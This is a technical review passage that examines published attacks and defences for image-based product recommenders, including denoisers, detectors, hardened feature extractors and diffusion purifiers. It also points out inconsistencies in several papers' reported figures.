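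Each item supplies four images: the clean picture C, the attacked picture A, and their denoised versions C′ and A′. These form six pairs. The three pairs without A should be close: (C, C′), (C, A′) and (C′, A′). The three pairs with A should be far apart: (A, C), (A, A′) and (A, C′). The loss for one item is

L = −ln( Σ_close e^(s/τ) / Σ_all e^(s/τ) )

where s is the cosine similarity of the two vectors in a pair and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. L_contr is the average over all items. As an example, let τ = 0.5. If all six pairs have the same similarity, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the close pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and the others 0.1, the loss falls to 0.18.

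After training, the detector measures the distance between f(x) and f(T(x)) and flags the image if that distance exceeds 0.2. Yin and colleagues chose this threshold empirically but do not say which images they used. If they used the test images, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high.

The design has a weakness that no training of f can fix. If the denoiser leaves an attacked image unchanged, then T(x) = x, the distance is zero, and the detector labels the image clean, so the attack gets past both parts. Yin and colleagues describe the two parts as complementary, with the detector mattering more at large budgets and the denoiser at small ones. That may be true for pixel noise, but it isn't true for attacks that the denoiser leaves unchanged.

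### The joint loss and the training data

The full loss adds the parts together:

L = L_pix + α·L_perc + β·L_contr + γ·L_rs

L_rs is VBPR's BPR loss, and the weights are α = 1, β = 100 and γ = 0.1. The detector's feedback is meant to help the denoiser and vice versa, but Yin and colleagues describe training the parts mostly one after another. The attacks on the training images all have a budget of ε = 16.

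| Stage | Epochs | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VBPR | about 100 | Clean |
| Denoiser, first stage | about 10 | Clean and FGSM |
| Denoiser, second stage | 3 | Clean, FGSM and PGD, about 1:1:1 |
| Detector | about 2 | Clean and FGSM, about 1:1 |

VBPR's parameters stay fixed while the denoiser trains. PGD images come in late because FGSM images are faster to make. If the first stage used equal numbers of clean and FGSM images, the denoiser trained on about six times as many FGSM images as PGD images. The detector's own training used no PGD images.

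Yin and colleagues hold out one interaction per user rather than a set of items, so the denoiser may have been trained on some of the test pictures. A test picture could have appeared in training as another user's purchase or as a randomly drawn item that a user hadn't bought.

### Recommendation quality under FGSM and PGD

The main test is untargeted. The table shows HR@10 for VBPR on Amazon Men at ε = 16, with each held-out item ranked against 100 random items. On clean images without the defence, HR@10 is 0.4261.

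| Attack | No defence | Denoiser | Denoiser with random resizing and padding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.0286 | 0.4103 | |
| PGD | 0.0000 | 0.0892 | 0.2719 |

The denoiser recovered 96% of the loss against FGSM but did badly against PGD. Its HR@10 of 0.0892 under PGD was slightly below the 0.099 expected from ordering the 101 items at random. Yin and colleagues themselves call the denoiser alone inadequate against PGD.

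The denoiser failed against PGD even though its training mix included PGD images. This is a worse result than failing against an unseen attack. The small share of PGD images in the mix may be part of the reason.

Random resizing and padding tripled the hit ratio to 0.2719. This suggests the remaining noise depends on exact pixel positions, which the resizing disturbs. A run with random resizing but no denoiser would show how much the denoiser contributes to this figure.

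Yin and colleagues give neither the number of iterations nor the step size of their PGD attack. The attack was strong enough to reduce the undefended system's hit ratio to zero, but it may not have converged against the defended system, and more iterations might have lowered that system's hit ratio below 0.2719.

They also don't report any attack computed through the denoiser, so the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know the denoiser exists. Testing the defence against an attacker who knows about it would require an adaptive attack.

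The untargeted attack may also be unusually powerful because it works on triples. Some users want a jacket that others don't, so the attack may produce a different altered picture of it for each user. An HR@10 of 0.0000 means that at most one of 34,244 users still had the right item in the top ten, which would be hard to achieve with one picture per item. A real shop normally shows everyone the same picture, so if the test used separate pictures, it overstates what an attacker could do, with or without the defence.

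### Figures that don't fit together

NDCG@10 is 0.1290 on clean images without a defence and 0.2332 under FGSM with the denoiser. If both figures are correct, attacking the images and then denoising them raised NDCG@10 by 81%, even though HR@10 fell slightly.

The clean figure can't be right. HR@5 on clean images is 0.3122, and each hit in the top five adds at least 1/log₂6, or 0.387, to the NDCG sum. The remaining hits, 0.4261 − 0.3122 = 0.1139, add at least 1/log₂11, or 0.289, each. NDCG@10 must therefore be at least

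0.3122 · 0.387 + 0.1139 · 0.289 = 0.154

The defended figure of 0.2332 is possible with an HR@10 of 0.4103. The apparent improvement thus comes from an error in the clean baseline.

An early version of the same paper supports this reading. In it, Yin and colleagues ranked the held-out item against only 20 random items. NDCG@10 fell 9%, from 0.4155 on clean images to 0.3791 under FGSM with the denoiser.

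Comparing the two versions raises a more serious problem. The table shows HR@10 on Amazon Men in both.

| | Against 20 items | Against 100 items | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, no defence | 0.7127 | 0.4261 | 0.598 |
| FGSM, no defence | 0.0465 | 0.0286 | 0.615 |
| FGSM, denoiser | 0.6669 | 0.4103 | 0.615 |
| PGD, denoiser | 0.1449 | 0.0892 | 0.616 |
| PGD, denoiser with random resizing | 0.4420 | 0.2719 | 0.615 |
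| Random order (calculated) | 0.4762 | 0.0990 | 0.208 |

Multiplying the four attacked figures from the early version by 0.61526 gives the later ones to four decimal places. The same factor turns the early defended NDCG@10 of 0.3791 into 0.2332. A real change in the number of sampled items would not scale all the figures by the same factor, because it would hardly change the hit ratio of a nearly perfect ranking but would cut that of a random one by almost 80%.

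Some of the later figures are also too high to be consistent with the early ones. The right item is in the top ten of 101 if at most 9 of 100 random items rank above it, and in the top five of 21 if at most 4 of 20 do. The second condition is easier to meet, so it should hold for more users. But under PGD with the denoiser and random resizing, the right item is in the top five of 21 for 24.1% of users in the early version, and in the top ten of 101 for 27.2% in the later one. Both figures can be right only if the models or attack images changed between the versions, and then the constant ratio would be a remarkable coincidence.

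Yin and colleagues also tested DVBPR, and every DVBPR figure is about 1.112 times the matching VBPR figure. DVBPR trains its own image network, so one would expect attacks and denoising to affect it differently from VBPR.

A rescaling step in the evaluation might explain both patterns. Yin and colleagues could settle this by releasing the rank of each user's held-out item. Until then, the results against 100 items and the DVBPR results are weak evidence of how much the defence protects.

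This matters most for PGD. In the later version, the defence with random resizing does 2.7 times as well as a random order. In the early version, its HR@5 of 0.2406 is almost the same as the 0.238 a random order would give, and its HR@10 is below chance. Yin and colleagues call the performance decent, but their early figures don't support that.

The FGSM result is more convincing. Against 20 items, the denoiser raised HR@5 from 0.0159 to 0.4580, compared with 0.5074 on clean images. On unattacked images, HR@5 fell only slightly, from 0.5074 to 0.5069 with the denoiser and to 0.5022 with the denoiser and random resizing together. These images were ordinary catalogue pictures, without the edits that honest sellers make.

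### The comparison with AMR

AMR hardly differed from plain VBPR in these tests. This may be because pixel noise at ε = 16 moves the extracted features much further than AMR's training perturbations do. Yin and colleagues suggest instead that AMR failed because the attack alters the images of both the wanted and the unwanted item. That explanation is less likely, because Tang and colleagues also perturb both items when they train AMR.

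The comparison also favours the denoiser because it trained on the same two attacks used in the test, at the same budget, whereas AMR trained only on changes to features. The results therefore don't show that denoising is better than adversarial training in general. An extractor adversarially trained on the same FGSM and PGD images would have been a fairer baseline.

### Detection accuracy

For the detector, Yin and colleagues used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. They compared the detector with ADDITION, which Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper of the same name. The table shows the share of images each detector labelled correctly.

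| | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | ε = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Men, Yin and colleagues | 88.3% | 94.6% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Amazon Men, ADDITION | 84.2% | 90.4% | 91.6% | 94.2% |
| Amazon Fashion, Yin and colleagues | 95.2% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| Amazon Fashion, ADDITION | 92.1% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 95.7% |

With 2,000 images, the margin of error is about one percentage point. The new detector is therefore ahead at the three smaller budgets, and the two are level at ε = 64.

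This tests the detector on new budgets, because it was trained only at ε = 16. It handled larger changes well, but on Amazon Men its error rate rose from 5.4% to 11.7% at ε = 8, and there is no result for ε = 4 or below. Yin and colleagues point out that attacks at ε = 8 do less harm to the recommendations. That makes the higher error rate somewhat less worrying for untargeted attacks, but a promotion attack could still be worthwhile at that budget.

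The paper does not say whether the attacked images in this test came from FGSM or PGD. If they came from FGSM, the ε = 16 column shows only that the detector recognises the attack it was trained on in other images. If they came from PGD, it shows that the detector also recognises an attack it was not trained on. A separate table gives an accuracy of 0.9462 for PGD, and the main result for Amazon Men at ε = 16 is 0.9461, so the main test may have used PGD, though the match could be a coincidence.

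The 1,000 clean images apparently came from items not used to train the denoiser. If the attacked images came from other items, differences between familiar and unfamiliar images could have made the detector's task easier. Using clean and attacked versions of the same new items would rule this out.

ADDITION was built for image classifiers. Its first stage chooses how much Gaussian noise (random noise with a bell-shaped distribution) to add to each image in order to mask a possible perturbation. Detectors of this kind raise an alarm when processing an image changes the classifier's label, but a recommender has no label to compare. Yin and colleagues therefore adapted the comparison and counted the recommender as affected when an item's score changed by more than 20%:

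|r − r*| / r > 0.2

Here r is the score with the clean picture and r* the score with the attacked one. A shop that receives an altered picture doesn't have the clean one, so it couldn't apply this rule. The score also depends on the user, and the ratio becomes unstable when r is close to zero. The comparison gives little evidence of how ADDITION would perform in a version designed for recommenders.

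The accuracy figures also don't show how many false alarms the detector would raise. If the errors at ε = 16 split evenly between the two classes, it would wrongly flag about 6,000 of the 110,636 Amazon Men pictures. Yin and colleagues also plot the two kinds of error separately, and a shop should use those plots to plan its checks.

Gaussian noise can also serve as a control for a detector. A detector that flags harmless random noise has learned to spot noise rather than attacks. Yin and colleagues include a check with such noise, but they leave distinguishing attacks from other harmless changes, such as JPEG compression, to future work.

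### Promotion attacks

Yin and colleagues also tested their defence against two attacks that promote an item. Liu and Larson's AIP raises the item's score directly, whereas TAaMR makes a classifier assign the item to a more popular category. Yin and colleagues measured the prediction shift and concluded that their defence extends to promotion attacks.

This would be the most interesting test in the paper if the denoiser had trained only on untargeted FGSM and PGD images, because the attacker's aim would be new. But the paper doesn't say whether the defence was first retrained on AIP and TAaMR images, which would make this another test of known attacks.

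Both attacks add faint pixel noise. If the defence succeeded against them without retraining, that would support a claim that it handles new attack objectives, but only for attacks that use pixel noise. It also wouldn't show how many shoppers still see the promoted item, because the prediction shift doesn't measure that.

### What each test supports

The table sorts the tests by what was new to the part of the defence under test.

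| Test | What was new | Claim that a good result supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denoiser, FGSM at ε = 16 | Same attack | It removes the noise of its main training attack |
| Denoiser, PGD at ε = 16 | Same attack | It removes PGD noise (the result was poor) |
| Denoiser, ε = 8, 32 and 64 | New budget | It works on weaker and stronger noise |
| Detector at ε = 16, if the test used FGSM | Same attack | It recognises its training attack on other images |
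| Detector at ε = 16, if the test used PGD | New method | It recognises pixel noise from a better search |
| Detector at ε = 8, 32 and 64 | New budget, and new method if PGD | It recognises weaker and stronger pixel noise |
| AIP and TAaMR, without retraining | New objective | It works on pixel noise made to promote an item |
| AIP and TAaMR, with retraining | Same attack | It can learn to handle promotion attacks |

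Yin and colleagues describe the result in the third row as good transferability, since the denoiser was trained only at ε = 16. They also report that attacks at ε = 8 did little harm to the recommender and that the denoiser protected it less well as ε grew. Success at ε = 8 is therefore easy to achieve, so the claim depends on the results at ε = 32 and 64.

No row involves a new way of changing the image, but the paper's abstract describes the detector as accurate and the defence as robust "across various types of adversarial attacks". The tests support this only if "types" means different methods, budgets and aims for pixel noise, and the defence protected poorly against PGD.

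Besides the problem of innocent changes, Yin and colleagues leave to future work training the denoiser and detector together by self-supervision, which needs no prepared labels. They also leave defending against attackers who alter pictures and purchase data at the same time. Such an attacker could use fake purchases to raise an item's latent factors γ_i, which neither a denoiser nor an image detector can correct.

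## Whether protection carries over to other families of attack

Yin and colleagues tested their denoiser only against pixel noise, so their results don't show whether it would help against a restyled or computer-generated photo. *Defence transfer* is protection against attacks the defence wasn't trained on. (The word "transfer" more often refers to an attack that works on several models.) The published tests on recommenders give some support for transfer from one kind of pixel noise to another, but very little for transfer to other changes in a picture.

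### Why protection may carry over

Two attacks with different aims can produce the same picture. Take the untargeted attack on the BPR loss L, for one user u, a chosen item i and an item j that the user did not choose. With respect to the pixels of j's picture, the chain rule gives

∇L = (1 − σ(r_ui − r_uj)) · ∇r_uj

The factor in front is always positive, so this gradient has the same sign at every pixel value as ∇r_uj, the gradient followed by an attacker who wants to promote j to this user. FGSM uses only the signs, so both attackers produce exactly the same image, and a defence trained on one attack is also trained on the other.

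The match weakens when the attacker wants to reach many users. Liu and Larson's insider attack adds up the scores of all users. For VBPR, that sum is the number of users times γ̄ · E f_i, plus terms that the picture doesn't affect, where γ̄ is the average user vector. The attack therefore pushes the features in the direction γ̄E. In the opening section's example, the directions for the two users are (1, 3) and (2, −3), which average to (1.5, 0). An attack on the first user raises both features, but an attack on both users raises only the first feature. Training on perturbations aimed at single users may not prepare a model well for one aimed at the average user.

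Gradient attacks can also leave similar noise in the image, because they push many pixel values towards the limit of the same budget. A denoiser trained on one of these attacks may therefore work against another. But the similarity has limits, since Yin and colleagues' denoiser did badly against PGD even after training on some PGD images.

AMR's linear score gives it broad protection, which is another reason to expect transfer. If a ranking tolerates every feature change up to a certain size, it tolerates any noise, warping or caption that changes the features by no more than that. A purifier lacks this benefit because it has to undo the change in the image itself.

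### Why it may fail

Training may not cover attacks with a new objective. For example, an attacker who copies a best-seller moves an image's features towards the best-seller's, which may lie far from those of the clean image and in a direction that no training perturbation took.

An attack can also fall outside the training range because it limits the change to the image in a different way. Noise with a budget of 8 can change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by up to 8, for a total (Euclidean) length of up to 8 · √150,528, or about 3,104. A sticker of 16 by 16 pixels that shifts every value beneath it by 100 has a smaller total length, 100 · √768, or about 2,771, but it exceeds the cap on single values more than twelvefold. Moving the photo one pixel to the left can break both limits if the picture has sharp edges, though no shopper would notice the shift.

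A purifier may have nothing to remove when an attack makes a new kind of change, such as adding a caption or a second product. Unlike noise, these additions look like part of the product photo, so a denoiser that erased captions would also erase those of honest sellers.

Training against one attack can even make a model more vulnerable to others, because the model may specialise. In the tests by Kang and colleagues described earlier, training on very large L∞ noise improved resistance to that noise but reduced resistance to other attacks.

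### Hardened image classifiers inside recommenders

An obvious defence is to extract image features with a classifier that has already been adversarially trained. This works only if the training that protects the classifier's labels also protects the recommender's rankings.

The attack used to test this comes from *TAaMR* (Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra, 2020). The attacker picks a category that the recommender rarely shows, such as socks, and alters its pictures until the extractor classifies them as something more popular, such as running shoes. Di Noia et al. tried it with FGSM and PGD on VBPR and AMR and found that the recommendation lists changed.

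In *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders*, Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues built a larger experiment on the same attack and called it Visual Adversarial Recommendation (VAR). On Amazon Men, they altered pictures of sandals to pass as running shoes, and on Tradesy, they altered pictures of suits to pass as trench coats. In both cases, the recommender showed the target category about four times as often as the original.

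The attacker knew the extractor completely and used FGSM and PGD at ε = 4 and 8, and Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W). The extractor was a ResNet-50 trained in one of three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training at ε = 4, or "free" adversarial training, which saves time by updating the network and the perturbation in the same backward pass. Each extractor supplied image features to VBPR, AMR or a factorization machine, a more general recommender that takes the features as extra inputs. The recommender was retrained on the altered images after every attack, so the test covers an attacker whose images enter the training data.

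They measured how often the classifier chose the target category, how far the features moved (the mean squared difference before and after the attack), and how many items of the attacked category reached users' lists. Their formula defines the last measure as a share of the list, but the printed values grow with list length and seem to be counts. The table shows results for undefended VBPR on Tradesy.

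| Attack | Classifier fooled | Feature change (thousandths) | Attacked items per top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 0.41 |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 83% | 21.4 | 0.52 |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 93% | 46.3 | 0.73 |
| C&W | 100% | 25.9 | 0.45 |
| PGD, ε = 4 | 100% | 53.5 | 1.26 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 100% | 175.7 | 1.70 |

Three attacks fooled the classifier every time, but C&W hardly affected the lists, while another attack quadrupled the number of suits in them. Unlike the classifier's error rate, the change in features distinguishes these three cases. C&W probably did little harm here because it looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. An evaluator who chooses the attack that most often fools a classifier could therefore end up with one that barely affects the ranking.

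An attack's effect on the recommendation lists depends on the direction of the feature change as well as its size, as the score formula implies. On Amazon Men, FGSM at ε = 8 and PGD at ε = 4 moved the features almost equally far (36.3 and 36.9), but the lists contained 0.61 attacked items after FGSM and 1.09 after PGD, compared with 0.64 without an attack.

Hardening the extractor made the features change much less under attack. On Amazon Men, the change under PGD at ε = 8 fell from 135 to 0.28, and under C&W from 20.5 to 2.8. Some of the drop could come from the hardened network producing smaller feature values in general. Dividing the change by the typical distance between two clean pictures' features would correct for this.

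Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hardened extractors do not protect the ranking. They report that C&W raised the number of attacked items in the top 20 by 69% on average for VBPR with a hardened extractor. The detailed figures for Amazon Men make their conclusion doubtful.

| VBPR, Amazon Men: attacked items per top 20 | Ordinary extractor | Adversarial training | Free adversarial training |
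| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| C&W | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

With adversarial training, the number of sandals roughly doubles under every attack, even under FGSM at ε = 4, where the squared feature change is 85 times smaller than under C&W. Averaged over all the hardened cases, the gain is 67% under this weak attack and 69% under C&W. Since the increase hardly depends on the strength of the attack, it probably has another cause.

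The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. With adversarial training, VBPR's Recall@20 for all products fell from 0.0193 without an attack to 0.0129 under PGD and 0.0124 under C&W. Altering only the pictures of sandals should not reduce accuracy across all products by a third. The attacked runs all have about the same recall as the ordinary extractor (0.0127), so the unattacked runs with hardened extractors may have differed in some other way, such as their training settings.

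If the ordinary extractor's clean result is the right baseline, hardening worked quite well, limiting PGD at ε = 8 to 0.62 attacked items, compared with 1.57 without hardening. Settling the question would require retraining each recommender several times on clean pictures, with the same settings as the attacked runs, to see how much the count varies.

The factorization machine's Recall@20 on Amazon Men was 0.0027, which is what a random order would give (20 places among 7,371 items). Its attacked items changed by only 8.7% on average, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because altering the pictures can't affect a recommender that doesn't use them.

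On Amazon Men, AMR with an ordinary extractor did worse than VBPR against PGD at ε = 8, which raised the number of sandals in AMR's top 20 from 0.39 to 2.13. The same attack did not raise the number on Amazon Women. AMR's training on feature changes evidently did not protect it reliably against pixel noise of this size.

*A Study of Defensive Methods to Protect Visual Recommendation Against Adversarial Manipulation* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, SIGIR 2021) continued this work. Merra, who worked on both papers, describes an enlarged experiment with 156 combinations and five recommenders in the thesis cited earlier. One of the added recommenders is DVBPR, whose image network cannot be hardened as a classifier because it has no labels. The DVBPR results mentioned earlier therefore have no hardened version for comparison.

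### Attacks on the ranking itself

Dependence on category labels limits attacks like TAaMR. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* points out that such an attack may fail when the item already belongs to the popular category. For example, a seller of running shoes gains nothing from altering a picture so that the extractor labels it as running shoes.

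The attacks by Liu and Larson, called Adversarial Item Promotion (AIP), need no labels. Besides the insider attack, they include an expert attack, which makes the item's features resemble those of a popular product, the *hook item*, by minimising

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_hook)‖

where Φ is the extractor, x the seller's picture, δ the perturbation and x_hook the hook item's picture. The semantic attack adds no noise. It pastes a photo of the hook item next to the product, with a caption such as "match your jeans".

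Liu and Larson tested these on 1,000 items that nobody had bought. For each user, an ordinary recommender without images first picked 1,000 candidates. Liu and Larson then added one test item and one new item, and a visually aware recommender ranked all 1,002. The noise attacks had a budget of ε = 32. The table shows the share of users whose top five included the promoted item.

| | VBPR, Amazon Men | AMR, Amazon Men | VBPR, Tradesy | AMR, Tradesy |
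| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered picture | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.22% | 0.13% |
| Insider attack | 26.8% | 74.8% | 7.8% | 28.6% |
| Expert attack | 1.50% | 1.85% | 0.48% | 0.39% |
| Semantic attack | 0.27% | 0.07% | 0.48% | 0.47% |

AMR made the insider attack about three times as successful. It seems to have helped against the semantic attack on Amazon Men, where the altered picture did worse than the original, but it made no difference on Tradesy. Each dataset had only one hook item, jeans in one and a grey coat in the other, so the difference between datasets may be due to the hook item rather than the defence.

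Liu and Larson may also have tested a version of AMR that differs from the original. They describe perturbing the recommender's parameters during training, whereas Tang and colleagues perturbed the image features. If Liu and Larson's code followed their description, the result is weaker evidence about the original AMR.

Merra and colleagues got a more favourable result for AMR in their tests of AiD. On two Amazon datasets, they measured the relative change in the promoted items' hit rate under the insider attack and Cohen and colleagues' attack. This change was 0.30 to 0.51 times as large with AMR as with VBPR. AMR had not been trained on either attack, so this is modest evidence that protection against feature changes carries over to pixel noise. But the prediction shift on Amazon Men did not fall. It was 2.24 with AMR and 2.22 with VBPR under the insider attack, and 2.51 and 2.24 under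 Cohen and colleagues' attack. The hit rate is the better guide here because two separately trained recommenders can have different spreads of scores.

Combining the denoiser AiD with AMR helped in some cases and hurt in others. On Amazon Men, the ratio for Cohen and colleagues' attack rose from 0.08 with AiD alone to 0.26 with both defences, while on the other Amazon dataset it fell from 0.69 to 0.21. An evaluator therefore can't infer how a combination of defences will perform from tests of each one alone.

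Liu and Larson also ran TAaMR-style attacks in their own setting. The FGSM version raised the share of users with the item in VBPR's top five by 0.14 percentage points on Amazon Men and 1.83 on Tradesy, while a 20-step PGD version lowered it slightly on both. The insider attack raised it by 26.6 and 7.6 points, respectively. On Tradesy, the FGSM version beat the expert attack, which added only 0.26 points, so an attack on the ranking is not always stronger.

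They then tried two simple purifiers, JPEG compression and reducing the number of bits per colour value, on 100 items. They counted a defence as successful only if it brought the promoted item's hit rate down to that of an ordinary new item. Across twelve combinations of recommender, dataset and purifier, the defence succeeded against the insider attack in one and against the expert attack in eight. At the strongest settings, images keep little information about the product, so some of these successes would be useless to a shop. The criterion also hides partial protection, because a purifier that removed 90% of an attack's gain would still count as a failure.

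The budget matters much more for some recommenders than for others. With VBPR on Amazon Men, the insider attack put an item into 29% of users' top fives at ε = 4 and 36% at ε = 32. With DVBPR, the figures were 0.5% and 70%. A shop that tested DVBPR only at ε = 4 might decide it needed no defence.

Liu and Larson also considered a detector that checks for manipulated images at upload. They expect one to be feasible for their noise attacks if the defender knows the exact attack and its settings, but hard to build for the semantic attack, whose images look like ordinary advertising.

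### Attacks that don't look like pixel noise

Three newer attacks also change the image in ways other than adding pixel noise directly. The table sets them beside the semantic attack.

| Attack | How the image changes | Does ε describe the change? | Defence tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic attack | A popular product appears beside the item | No | AMR |
| SPAF | The picture takes on the visual style of popular items | No | AMR |
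| IPDGI | A diffusion model regenerates the picture with a perturbation mixed into its noise | Only the mixed-in perturbation | AMR |
| AUV-Fusion | A diffusion model regenerates the picture after a shift in its compressed version | No | AMR |

All four were tested against the same defence, which was designed for small changes to features. None of these tests included a denoiser, a diffusion purifier or a detector, which are the defences most likely to treat a regenerated picture differently from noise.

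#### IPDGI

The attack in *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* is called IPDGI. It groups the catalogue's pictures by similarity, takes the most popular item in the target's group as a reference, and computes a perturbation that brings the target's features closer to the reference's. It adds this perturbation to the random noise that a diffusion model applies to the target's picture. The model then removes the noise step by step, guided to stay close to the original picture. This is meant to remove the visible noise but keep the perturbation's effect on the features.

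In this attack, ε limits the perturbation before the diffusion model processes it, not the difference between the final picture and the original. It works poorly as a budget because raising it did not consistently strengthen the attack, which was most effective at ε = 256 but more effective at 32 and 64 than at 128. An evaluator should instead measure the change in the finished picture, with SSIM or a test on human viewers.

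The attack's effects were mostly small. On Amazon Beauty, it raised the share of users with a promoted item in VBPR's top five from 0.95% to 1.49%, a relative gain of 57%. The share for the top ten rose only from 2.70% to 2.73%, so most of the top-five gain came from moving items up within top-ten lists that already contained them. With AMR, the top-five share rose from 1.83% to 1.87%, a relative gain of 2%.

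AMR showed no such benefit on Amazon Baby, where the gain was 5% with AMR and 4% with VBPR. That dataset had only six promoted items, compared with 112 in Amazon Beauty. Together, the two results don't show that AMR stops the attack, and the 4% gain against VBPR, which is undefended, is too small for the Amazon Baby result to test a defence.

#### SPAF and AUV-Fusion

SPAF, an attack presented by Yang and colleagues in 2024, transfers the visual style of popular items to the target picture. *AUV-Fusion* compares it with an attack that works inside a diffusion model. The AUV-Fusion attacker sees the purchase histories of 10% of users but knows nothing about the recommender or its extractor. A network turns a profile of users' tastes into a perturbation of the compressed image, which has 3,136 numbers (4 × 28 × 28) instead of 150,528. The diffusion model then rebuilds the full picture from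 the perturbed version.

The attack's loss function balances three goals: keeping the content recognisable, keeping the structure similar and matching users' tastes. The attack has no limit on how much a pixel can change. An evaluator could vary its strength through the weights of these goals or the size of the injected perturbation, and should report how similar the image remains to the original at each setting.

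The next table shows the share of users on Amazon Men who had a promoted item in their top five.

| Attack | VBPR | AMR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert attack | 0.02% | 0.18% |
| Insider attack | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| SPAF | 0.24% | 0.49% |
| AUV-Fusion | 2.05% | 0.95% |

AUV-Fusion reached fewer than half as many users with AMR as without it, while the other three attacks reached more. The comparison doesn't include hit rates for unaltered pictures, so we can't tell how much AMR helped. The insider attack's hit rate was 0.12%, below the 0.17% that Liu and Larson measured for ordinary new items. The items were different, but the attack may not have promoted anything. In Liu and Larson's own test, where the attacker had full knowledge and the same budget, it reached 26.8%.

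In a control experiment with the injected perturbation set to zero, items with pictures rebuilt by the diffusion model still reached 0.82% of users' top fives on VBPR, more than three times SPAF's figure. Rebuilding a photo may therefore change an item's rank even without an attack. Tests of generative attacks all need this control, as do tests of diffusion purifiers, which also rebuild photos. A purifier applied to all pictures could raise some honest sellers' items and lower others without changing average accuracy much.

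### Purifiers that need no examples of the attack

The defender has to know which attacks to generate when training a denoiser like AiD. A diffusion purifier needs only normal images for training, so it was an early candidate for protecting recommenders against unknown attacks.

Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Visually-aware Federated Recommender Systems and Its Countermeasures*, used a diffusion model to defend federated recommenders, in which users' devices train a shared model without sending their purchase records to a central server. The diffusion model is used to purify each uploaded image and to detect attacked images. The attacker gradually alters an uploaded picture during training to raise the item's rank, and may also send manipulated model updates. The changes to the picture are faint perturbations, so good results against them are evidence that the defence works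 on pixel noise, but not that it would stop a restyled photo or a sticker.

The arithmetic of diffusion suggests why such a claim is hard to extend. To start purification, the model mixes the picture x with random noise z:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more noise. The difference between an attacked picture and a clean one is multiplied by √a, while the noise has a typical size of √(1 − a). Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a change of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale becomes 0.063 and a change of 100 becomes 0.784.

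| | a = 0.9 | a = 0.054 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the picture's contrast that remains | 95% | 23% |
| Pixel noise of 8, relative to the random noise | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Sticker that changes values by 100, relative to the random noise | 2.35 | 0.19 |

At a = 0.9, the random noise is about five times as large as the attacker's noise but less than half as large as the change made by the sticker. Making the random noise about five times as large as the sticker's change would require a = 0.054, which leaves so little of the photo that the model would have to generate much of the product itself. The comparison is rough because a purifier can also use the pattern across many pixels, but it shows why a setting that works for faint noise may do nothing to a visible edit.

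IPDGI, a diffusion-generated attack, passes its perturbation through a model that removes unnatural noise. Any perturbation that remains may therefore also survive a purifier based on a similar model. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* recommends image reconstruction over compression as a defence, but does not test either against IPDGI.

### Evidence from image classification

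Researchers have studied transfer for longer, and with more varied attacks, in image classifiers. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one model can resist several kinds of attack at once. They proved that, in a simple statistical setting, increasing resistance to one type of perturbation must reduce resistance to another. In their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, models trained on several attacks were less robust than models trained on each attack separately. For digits, training on L∞, L1 and L2 noise together gave only 50% accuracy.

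When a shop adds a new attack family to the training set, it may gain protection against that family but lose some protection against the old ones, so the evaluator has to test all of them again after each addition. The proof covers a simplified setting and doesn't show how large the trade-off will be in a particular recommender.

To defend against unseen attacks, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a model on attacks limited by a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations, rather than by the change to each pixel. This distance tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do, and training on attacks within the limit covers faint noise, slight warping and slight recolouring together. They tested the model against five kinds of attack it had not trained on, and counted a picture as safe only if all five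 failed. By this measure, its accuracy was more than double that of the next best model.

Perceptual training suits extractors well because both rely on a network's internal activations. AMR perturbs such activations too, but it leaves the extractor unchanged, whereas perceptual training changes it. Perceptual training protects less against the semantic attack, because adding a second product to the photo is a large perceptual change.

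In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen, Genewein and colleagues trained a small network to detect images altered by one attack, and it also detected images altered by similar and weaker attacks. It is therefore unsurprising when a detector succeeds on a new budget or a related gradient attack, as Yin and colleagues' detector did. But there is no obvious reason to expect a detector that has learned the traces of gradient noise to flag a change of style.

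### From classification to ranking

The size of an effect measured on a classifier doesn't carry over to a recommender, and the order of results may not either. A perturbation that stops short of the classifier's decision boundary does no harm there because the label stays the same, but it can still lift an item past its nearest competitors in a ranking. The reverse also occurs in the VAR results, where C&W fooled the classifier every time on Tradesy but hardly changed the recommendation lists.

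An attack's effect on an item's rank also depends on the scores of competing items, and a classifier's accuracy doesn't reflect this. Raising an item's score by a fixed amount may move it up hundreds of places if many items have similar scores, but none if the next item is far ahead.

An evaluator can still use the classification attacks if they measure the effects in the recommender. For each attack family, it helps to record how far the features move with and without the defence, how much the item's score changes, and how many users then see the item. If the defence reduces the feature change for every family, there is some reason to expect it to protect against another family that acts through the same features. If it reduces the change only for pixel noise, it has probably learned to handle only that noise. An evaluator should also vary the content of an edit before counting a family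 as covered, since AMR's protection against Wang and colleagues' edits disappeared when the keywords and fonts changed.

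## Testing against attackers who know the defence

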